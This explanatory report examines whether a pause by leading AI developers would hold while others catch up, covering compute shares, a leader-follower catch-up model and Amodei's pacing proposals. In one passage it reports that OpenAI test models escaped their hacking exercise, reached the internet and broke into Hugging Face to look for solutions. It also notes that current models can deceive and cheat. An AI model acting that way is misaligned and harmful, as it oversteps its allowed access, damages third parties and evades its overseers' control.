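# Why a pause by the leading AI developers may not be enough, and proposals for an international body to license advanced AI

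## What a frontier-only pause is and who it leaves out

A frontier-only pause is a halt or slowdown in artificial intelligence (AI) development that binds the leading developers and leaves everyone behind them free to continue. "Frontier" means the most capable AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. In 2026 these are mainly the American companies OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. A system at the frontier in 2023 would be unremarkable today, so any rule for "the frontier" needs a way to determine whom it covers.

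Developers build such a system by training it. They run vast amounts of text and other data through a mathematical model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. People in the field call both the chips and the work they do compute, and they measure the work of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. More compute has generally produced more capable systems, and chips are easier to count than ideas, so many proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule may be a ban, a duty to report, or a requirement to hold a licence, which is permission a developer must get before building a system. A licensing body would be an international organisation that grants or refuses licences, directly or through its member states.

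A pause stops development for a time, while pacing deliberately slows the growth of capabilities. A government or a group of companies could apply either to the leading developers alone, and in both cases the worry is that developers behind them would keep advancing.

They also advance partly by learning from the leaders. One way is distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer puts many questions to a rival's system and trains its own model on the answers, which spares it some of the work the rival had to do. In the summer of 2026, according to Willison's weblog, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation "operations."

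### How a rule comes to bind only the leaders

The standard example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released less than a month earlier, for at least six months. It did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly.

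The call formally applied to everyone, but a laboratory that could not yet match GPT-4 had nothing to stop. The institute acknowledged this in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), describing the people it was addressing as "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability". Nobody can measure in advance whether an unbuilt system will be "more powerful than GPT-4", so the FAQs suggested using training compute as a stand-in and pausing runs above some threshold.

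A pause with a fixed limit at GPT-4's level lets followers catch up to that level and then stops them too, if they obey. If the pause instead applies only to named companies, the others face no limit and can overtake the leaders while they wait. The signatories of the 2023 open letter chose a fixed limit, but they had no power to enforce it, least of all on a laboratory in a country whose government had not agreed.

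The institute anticipated the objection that other countries would catch up during a pause, and replied that six months was too short for that. This is a reasonable reply for a six-month pause, but the institute conceded in the same document that the governance work the pause was meant to make room for would take longer. The reply therefore doesn't address whether other countries would catch up in the time that work needed. No leading developer paused, so nobody found out how much ground the others would have gained.

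A more recent case shows the same pattern under legally binding rules. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials judged that it had similar capabilities. These measures governed the release of finished models, not training. Still, the burden fell on whoever reached a given capability first, and developers with weaker models lost nothing.

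### Who stays free

The nearest outsiders are rival labs in the leaders' own country. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to stop, Meta could continue, and so could xAI, which Elon Musk founded, or younger firms such as Thinking Machines. These firms need not run short of chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that frontier labs use no more than half of all AI compute. It calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work and expects the share of Anthropic and OpenAI to grow quickly. Much of the hardware belongs to cloud companies, which rent it out. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A follower with enough money could, in principle, rent some of what a pausing leader gave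 up.

Chinese laboratories are the most often discussed outsiders, because no American rule or agreement among American companies binds them. The main ones are Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary, cites an estimate that American developers lead by about six and a half months. Chinese companies also work outside China. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, which the export controls allowed.

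A frontier-only pause also leaves out developers of open-weight models, who publish their models' weights so that anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and train them further. This group overlaps with the previous one, since Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model soon after releasing it in July 2026. Open weights pose a separate difficulty because, even if a pause stops a company from training its next model, people still have the copies of its last one that they downloaded, and anyone with enough chips can go on improving those.

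The remaining group is state projects, which a rule written for companies may miss. The think tank Center for a New American Security estimated that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*. India, Japan and Singapore are backing domestic infrastructure and models. French President Emmanuel Macron has invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment so that they depend less on the United States and China. Most of these efforts are far from the frontier, so they matter more for a long pause than for a short one.

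### Where the computing power is

Compute gives a rough idea of how much each of these groups could do while not bound by the pause. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI machines around the world, found that the United States hosted about 75% of their total performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a count based on customs records and domestic production data. It found that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

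The European Union's share is under 5%, according to a secondhand figure in *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a note from the bank MUFG that credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The share used to be larger. Data accompanying the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) imply that the Union had about 11% of existing capacity at the end of 2020. Figures from those years deserve some caution. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* shows China's share rising to about 40% by early 2022 and then falling, but says it is unclear whether the rise was real or came from gaps in the data.

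China's share also depends a lot on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding chips smuggled into China despite export controls. Epoch's median estimate is that the smuggled chips are equivalent to 660,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of compute), roughly a third of China's total compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes chips that Chinese firms use remotely in other countries, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch estimates for the whole world. ChinaTalk says its estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

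A pause that bound only the American leaders would not cover the roughly 5% to 14% of the world's AI compute that is in Chinese hands. It would also miss a larger amount in the United States. If the frontier laboratories use less than half of the world's compute, and more than 70% of it is in the United States, then at least 20% of the world's compute is in the United States but outside those laboratories. Much of that is used for other work, and owning chips is not the same as knowing how to build a frontier system. The US government could close the American part of this gap by law, but not the Chinese part.

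### Why the question became urgent in 2026

For three years after the 2023 letter, it was mostly outsiders who demanded a pause. In 2026 people inside the leading companies began to ask for the means to slow down, mainly because of the automation of AI research. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that AI systems already write software and analyse experiments for the people who build the next systems, and that if they came to do this with little human involvement, each generation could speed up the next. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. If it happens, a lead or a delay of a few months could matter much more than before.

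An accident in July increased the worry. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, on hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models exploited an unknown software flaw, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had concluded that it might hold the solutions to the exercises.

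On 28 July 2026, days after the news of the breach, employees of the leading laboratories published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One early copy had 1,171 signatures, and more people signed later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They said that their companies could be close to automating AI research, that society may need the option to gain time, and that competition puts pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Their only request was that the US government support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

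The signatories did not ask anybody to pause or slow down yet. They named no threshold, licensing body or list of countries. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who supports the statement, thinks this restraint made so many signatures possible, since people could sign without agreeing that the time to act had come. It also let people with very different views sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he believes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thinks an arrangement could begin with the United States and China alone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an outside group that has long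 warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the wording played down the danger.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that Anthropic had called on the major laboratories a month earlier to consider a coordinated pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a general belief among American developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no single laboratory can risk starting it.

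Almost all the signatories are people whom a frontier-only pause would bind. The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 names, and 98% of them come from four companies: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. The signatories seem well aware of their group's limits, which is presumably why they asked for an international effort rather than a promise from their employers.

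People who take the problem seriously disagree about what to do about developers outside the pause. Some think the leading developers can slow down alone, at least while their lead lasts. Others want an international body to decide who may build advanced AI. It could ban everyone from building it, be the only one to build it, or license several developers. Some would do neither, because they expect slowing down to do more harm than good or distrust any body with the power to enforce a slowdown.

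## The argument that others catch up with a leader who stops

People who object to a frontier-only pause usually say that it would not last long enough to be useful. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants countries to agree to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The team argues that a halt by the leading country alone would probably not be enough, since the runner-up "will simply catch up and then continue development as before".

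With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and finding out may take years.
2. An unsafe superintelligence endangers everyone, whoever builds it.
3. If the leader stops, the follower keeps working and reaches the leader's level before those years are up.
4. The follower does not stop there.
5. So a halt by the leader alone delays the danger without removing it.

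The conclusion depends on how the time in step 3 compares with the time in step 1, so the claim that the follower will catch up settles little without an estimate of how many months that would take. Somebody who thinks that the safety work needs six months and that the follower needs a year to catch up can accept the rest of the argument and still favour a pause by the leader.

Both supporters and opponents of pausing use this argument. MIRI uses it to argue for a treaty. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of an American-Chinese agreement repeatedly concedes that a unilateral pause would fail, but the opponent keeps arguing against a unilateral pause.

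Companies make the same argument about one another. Early versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's main justification was that the level of risk depends on every frontier developer, and that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, uses the same reasoning. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the more responsible companies could no longer do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has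 not yet arisen. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, which is a reason to examine the argument closely.

### Drawing level, going past and being less careful

People who say that a follower will catch up may mean that it will draw level with the leader, that it will overtake the leader, or that it will get there with less concern for safety. MIRI combines all three claims when it describes the common fear: countries do not want to give up their advantages only to be overtaken by "other, less safety-conscious countries". But each claim could be true without the next.

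A follower may be able to reach the capability at which the leader stopped by copying alone. To go further, it has to do things that nobody has done before, and a developer that depends heavily on copying may slow down a lot once it has nobody to copy from. The follower may also decide to stop. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that China might follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI development to proceed safely.

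Being ahead or behind does not determine how careful a developer is. For example, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, one of the leaders.

How much each claim matters also depends on who is making the argument. MIRI thinks that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods would probably cause human extinction, so its argument requires only that a follower overtake the leader and keep going. A reckless follower would be worse, but a careful one that kept going would be nearly as bad. Anthropic thinks that a careful developer at the frontier improves matters, so its argument depends on the rivals being less careful. If their protections were equally good, it would be hard to say what the world lost when they took the lead.

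Some people worry more about the follower's politics than about its safety practices. In an essay on two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. On this view, an authoritarian government should not lead even if it took every sensible precaution.

### Why a halted leader can stay ahead for longer than its lead

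The simplest estimate of how long a leader can stop is the length of its lead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Alexander imagines the West on the verge of creating dangerous AI, with China two years behind. The right length for a pause then seems to be just under two years. But he notes that nobody may know how long the lead is, or when dangerous AI is close.

Another difficulty is that the estimate assumes a follower's speed does not depend on what the leader does, so a follower two years behind will need two years to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, drops that assumption in a small mathematical model of a leader and a follower.

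In the model, the follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds an amount *a* to its capability every month. It also learns from the leader, through published work, for example, or by distilling the leader's models. Gan calls this diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G* and the share is δ (delta), the follower's total speed is

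*a* + δ*G*.

The idea is that a follower has less to learn from the leader as it catches up, and very little once it is almost level.

Now the leader halts. The gap shrinks by *a* + δ*G* a month, so the diffusion term shrinks with it, while the follower's own research continues at the same rate. The follower starts quickly and finishes slowly. Solving the equation for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

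*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G* / *a*.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader halts. If *u* is 4, the follower was getting four times as much progress from the leader as from its own work.

To compare this with the raw lead, Gan supposes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt, so that both were moving at *a* + δ*G*. The raw lead is then the gap divided by that speed, *G* / (*a* + δ*G*). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves an expression that contains only *u*:

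*T* / raw lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

With no diffusion, the ratio is 1 and the simple estimate is right. The ratio rises with *u* without limit (Gan's Proposition 1), so the more a follower's progress depends on the leader, the longer a leader that stops will stay ahead.

### A worked example

If the raw lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9 / 4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt. Since *T* is 12, δ must be ln(4.9) / 12, or about 0.13, so diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month.

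One unit of capability is the progress the leader made in a month before the halt. Before the halt, both parties advance by 1 unit a month and the follower is 6 units behind. About 0.8 of the follower's monthly unit comes from what it learns from the leader, and 0.2 from its own research. With these values, Gan's equation gives the following path, shown alongside that of a follower that learns nothing from the leader.

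| Months since the halt | Gap, follower with 80% diffusion | That follower's monthly progress | Gap, follower with no diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | already past |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | already past |

The follower that relies on diffusion closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. The follower with no diffusion catches up in six months, because it was already doing all its own research at full speed and the halt doesn't change its pace.

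In the table, MIRI's phrase "as before" fits the follower with no diffusion, but not the first follower. The first follower draws level with the halted leader in month 12 and can then pass it, but at a fifth of its former speed, because it has only its own research left.

A leader who wants to pause gains time by cutting off what a given follower can copy. In a fuller version of the model, Gan finds that halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The comparison above shows only that, of two followers equally fast before the halt, a leader would rather be followed by one that mostly copies than by one that mostly invents.

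In the fuller version, compute doubles every six months and AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, so no developer's speed is constant. Gan again assumes the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up. For that to happen, diffusion must account for 81% of the follower's initial progress and close 10.6% of the gap each month. The share is almost the same as in the simpler version, but the monthly rate differs because the follower's own research accelerates while it catches up.

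### A leader who slows down without stopping

A leader that slows to a steady speed *v* stays ahead if *v* is at least *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. The gap *G* changes by *v* − *a* − δ*G* each month and drifts towards (*v* − *a*) / δ, the size at which the leader and follower progress equally fast. When *v* is at least *a*, this size is not negative, so the follower never gets past. If *v* is smaller than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches its goal first. These results are the main part of Gan's Proposition 2.

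In the worked example, the follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's former speed. A leader that slowed to half speed would therefore keep its lead permanently, though the gap would shrink from 6 units towards about 2.2. A leader that slowed to a tenth of its former speed would lose the lead after about 16 months, only four months later than if it had stopped altogether.

However, a leader can stay ahead and still lose part of its lead. At half speed, its catch-up time, meaning how long it could halt completely before others caught up, would fall from 12 months towards 7. The leader could then stop for less time later, when the systems might be more dangerous and a stop more useful.

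In the accelerating version, the condition for staying ahead is even easier to meet, because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full-speed pace when the two are at the same capability. Gan also assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed, so a leader that cuts its research compute drastically loses much less speed. A leader that normally puts 50% of its compute into making its models more capable could cut this to about 0.86% and never be overtaken. But near that limit the follower almost catches up, which leaves the leader practically no time to respond to anything. In one of Gan's examples just below the limit, with 0.5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety, the follower overtakes the leader after about 20 months.

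### Followers with the leader's chips

These results depend on the follower doing little research of its own. Gan calculates that the follower in the accelerating version does as much research as the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. This looks low for China as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies have about 5% of the world's AI compute and the leading laboratories have at most half, so Chinese companies together should have at least a tenth as much as those laboratories. Their chips are spread over many firms, which also use them to serve customers, so the effective figure could still be quite small.

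A modest increase in the pace of the follower's own research would shorten the catch-up time. If that research runs at 27% of the leader's pace instead of 13%, the follower catches up in 9.1 months instead of 12. At 42%, it takes 7.6 months. Both figures assume that diffusion is reduced so that the follower stays six months behind until the leader stops. Under Gan's assumption about returns to compute, the leader could match these followers' research with about 7% and 18% of its compute.

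In the extreme case, a follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it. If the follower starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. It takes less than six months because compute keeps growing, so the follower has more chips than the leader had when it did the same work.

This case applies better to rival laboratories within one country than the Chinese example does. An American laboratory behind the frontier can buy or rent the same chips as the leaders, and may be only slightly behind them. With equal compute and a lag of two months, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of about 1.8 months. Any diffusion, such as through employees who change jobs, would shorten it further. The simple estimate that a leader can pause for the length of its lead is therefore too short when the follower is mostly copying and has few chips, and slightly too long when the follower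 has equal compute and merely started late. An American laboratory that stopped alone could expect to lose its place within months, perhaps weeks.

The leader-follower model fixes the follower's programme in advance, so it leaves out how rivals might react to the halt. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), competing laboratories choose their speed. Each gains commercially from arriving earlier and bears only part of the risk its speed creates. In the main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen to serve their joint interests would stretch this to 69 months.

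If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down too, but only partly, so risk falls by less than it would under a common rule. This makes a unilateral pause somewhat more effective than Anthropic's argument suggests, but it still supports the conclusion that a voluntary promise about speed achieves little unless it binds every laboratory. Gan also warns that the rivals' response depends on how the commercial prize works, and that they will not necessarily slow down.

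### Where the 6 and the 12 come from

Both numbers are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The project estimated that the American lead over China "is about 4-8 months" and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It gave the longer figure because, in its view, much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. Gan uses the middle of the range for the raw lead and describes the inputs as judgments that define a scenario.

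The 80% figure therefore isn't evidence that Chinese developers depend on American ones. The forecasters arrived at a year by starting from the belief that much of China's progress comes from diffusion. Gan then worked back from that year to the amount of diffusion it implies, so the figure reflects the belief they started with. The calculation does make that belief precise and gives researchers something to test.

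The answer is also quite sensitive to the raw lead. If the catch-up time is held at 12 months, a raw lead of 4 months implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and one of 8 months implies 58%. Once the follower had nothing left to learn from the leader, it would keep about 6% of its former speed in the first case and about 42% in the second.

The shape of the diffusion term is also an assumption. Closing a fixed share of the gap each month is plausible for gradual learning, but a follower that steals the leader's weights closes the whole gap as soon as it gets the stolen model running. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are currently far from being able to keep out the intelligence service of a major state. If that is right, the 12-month figure applies only to a follower that does not try to steal the leader's best model, or tries and fails.

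The reasoning behind Proposition 1 still holds despite these doubts. A follower that learns from the leader will slow down when the leader stops, so anyone who looks only at how closely it has been following will overestimate how fast it can catch up. How much they overestimate it is an empirical question.

### When being caught matters

If the follower catches up with the leader, or even passes it, that isn't obviously a disaster, because the leader can start again. Gan works through a case in which the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps advancing. The follower passes the leader long before the pause ends, but the leader is still first to reach the top of the scale, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It gets there in month 39.6.

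The leader can recover quickly because its compute doubles every six months during the three-year pause. It restarts with 64 times as much as it had and completes in under four months what would have taken 18. The follower stopped benefiting from diffusion when it took the lead. This result depends on somebody continuing to pay for the leader's chips for three years without a better model to sell. Gan treats the growth of compute as given and acknowledges that a slowdown could change how much people invest.

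In this example, being overtaken during a pause does no harm if all that matters is who reaches the top first. It does harm if the follower can use a temporary lead to gain something that the other side cannot later take back. Gan's later analysis of agreements between states assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in this way, and Gan acknowledges that the model of technical progress does not explain why. People who hold the catch-up argument usually have a reason in mind. For MIRI, the irreversible event is the creation of a superintelligence, so a follower only has to be ahead when that becomes possible. Those who worry about which governments will set the rules for AI must think that rules made during a short lead would outlast it.

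Being caught can also matter if the newcomer is more reckless than the leader. The follower then does not need to overtake the leader, since a careless developer is dangerous as soon as its systems are capable enough. Gan also assumes that the follower accumulates knowledge about safety at half the leader's rate, and it is possible to check how much depends on this assumption.

If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, and both countries then develop AI all the way to the top of the scale, the pause reduces the probability of a global catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. If the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, the same pause reduces it from 94% to 62%. The follower catches up at the end of the pause in both cases, but the pause reduces the risk far more when the follower is careful. These probabilities are high because Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's illustrative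 figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe for a single country developing at full speed, and they are not forecasts.

The result changes again if whoever finishes first can protect everyone, for example by using its AI to prevent an accident elsewhere. The pause then reduces the probability from 80% to 29%, even with the less careful follower, because the leader restarts in time to finish first and can then protect everyone from the follower's AI. So a person's view of the catch-up argument should depend a good deal on whether they expect the first very advanced AI to make later ones harmless. MIRI doesn't expect that of any AI built with present methods.

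Developers may also be reckless partly because a rival has caught up with them. Whatever their intentions, two developers that are level have less room to delay a release or repeat a test than one with a comfortable lead. The AI Futures Project raises this as a reason against slowing down too early, since the leader would then have less room to slow down later, when it would most want to. It adds, however, that if American security is poor but improving, going at full speed now might only give China better models to steal, and a slower start could leave the leader with more room when it needs it.

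## The view that leaders can slow down alone, within the length of their lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposed in September that AI companies in democratic countries slow down together, without waiting for China to agree. He accepts that a follower will catch up with a leader who stops for long enough, so he says the companies should give up at most as many months as they are ahead. Beyond that point, developers linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull in front. He argues that democracies should lengthen their lead as much as possible and use the time to work on safety.

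### Spending the lead and lengthening it

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside specialists with roughly the access of an employee, who check whether it follows its own safety practices. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would prevent such an agreement. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Unlike proposals that begin with a treaty, the plan allows the companies' agreement to go ahead even if talks with China fail.

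There is a good case for starting with a slowdown in the United States. A treaty could take years, and Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable version of the AI swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. American companies and Congress can act without China's consent. They can also speed up again if a Chinese developer comes closer than they expected, whereas a government bound by a treaty would first have to leave or break it.

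The time gained by slowing down is also more useful now than it was in 2023. Amodei thinks a slowdown then would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how those behaviours arise.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article about his later essay, he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. On that estimate, the lead would at best provide the low end of the extra time he wants, and only if the Americans used nearly all of it.

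This is presumably why he puts so much emphasis on lengthening the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backed in September: restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. In November he also called for blocking China's remote access to data centres. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) names three bills that would tighten the chip and equipment controls and that he wants Congress to pass: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. Chip controls slow the follower's own research, while security and anti-distillation measures reduce what it learns from the leader.

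Companies can do some of this themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that its safeguards cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. The chip measures need government action, and in September 2026 Amodei had only partial support from the Trump administration. The administration kept its controls on the most advanced chips, but NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that it was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 and had avoided harsher action against smuggling.

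### A waiting period before AI builds the next AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. thezvi complains that this leaves open whether Amodei would want a pause that included everybody. If he would still oppose one, the risk of China building the technology first is not his decisive objection.

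The essay proposes a law with five elements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them as risk assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing.

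The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Its purpose is to keep recursive self-improvement from running faster than people can study each new model. During the wait, the developer could keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the developer would do in a 90-day wait what would have taken 60 days with the new model, so it would lose 30 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, it would lose 45 days. The loss cannot exceed the wait itself, but it recurs with every generation. Three generations a year, at 30 days each, would use up three months of lead.

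Anthropic already observes a shorter wait. Freedom Bunker reports that the company bars any new model that advances the frontier from work on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. By the same arithmetic, a 14-day wait delays research by less than five days if the new model makes research 50% faster. That seems a small delay in exchange for two weeks of study, though it also does little to slow AI development.

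Anthropic gave up more in its other voluntary step, postponing the start of its next model's training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Freedom Bunker also reports an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in three months during that period.

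Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but said that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. That lobbying bears on whether Anthropic will work to pass the proposed law.

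Anthropic's delay also does not bind its American rivals. Amodei writes that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of any lead Anthropic has over them. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so releases alone don't show which companies are slowing down. One sceptic on social media suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint.

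Amodei replies that good practices spread through a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a safety practice attracts staff and customers who care about it, and its competitors copy the practice to keep up. Embedded evaluators are a fair example, because OpenAI promised to match that commitment soon after Anthropic made it. thezvi welcomes both promises but says that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. A practice is also harder to spread this way if it requires a company to give up months of its lead than if it requires only some office space and a willingness to accept a few awkward reports. Amodei evidently agrees, since he asks Congress to bind every frontier developer.

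### Why slowing down may cost less ground than expected

An American law would still not bind Chinese developers. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, concluded that the American lead would probably survive if the United States slowed down. It based this on the difference between how far behind Chinese developers are and how far behind they would be without American work to follow.

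ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, measured by public releases. It suspects the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. That figure relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation recovers about half of what China loses by having less compute.

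The analysis calls this kind of following "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding in another's slipstream. Besides distillation, drafting includes waiting until the Americans have shown which methods work, and buying training datasets a few months late at a fraction of the original price. As in Gan's model, a follower that drafts slows down when the leader does.

ChinaTalk applies this to two scenarios. One limits either the compute American companies can use for research or how far AI may automate that research. The other lets companies keep building at full speed but makes them hold each new model back longer for testing before public release.

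In the compute scenario, a company loses less of its lead than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last step took. American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and based on past patterns, that advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. Halving American compute would therefore shorten the lead by about three months, and cutting it by three quarters would shorten the lead by about six and a half. A seven-month lead could absorb the smaller cut, but the larger one would use up nearly all of it unless Chinese progress slowed too.

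That calculation assumes the cut sets the leaders back only once. A limit on automated research would shrink their lead more over time, because it would slow their progress every month while Chinese developers could automate without limit. A shortage of chips would still hold Chinese developers back, since automated researchers need compute both to run and to do experiments. ChinaTalk concludes that material restrictions would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

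Suppose Chinese laboratories gain six months of progress by learning from released American models, and American companies hold every new model for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would then have no new models to learn from during those months and would fall behind by roughly the length of the delay, while the Americans kept improving their models in private. The true gap would stay about the same, and ChinaTalk suggests it might even widen.

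The public would see a much smaller gap. If Chinese models trail American releases by seven months and American companies delay theirs by six, the two countries' best public models would at first seem almost level. ChinaTalk expects the American companies to lose some revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

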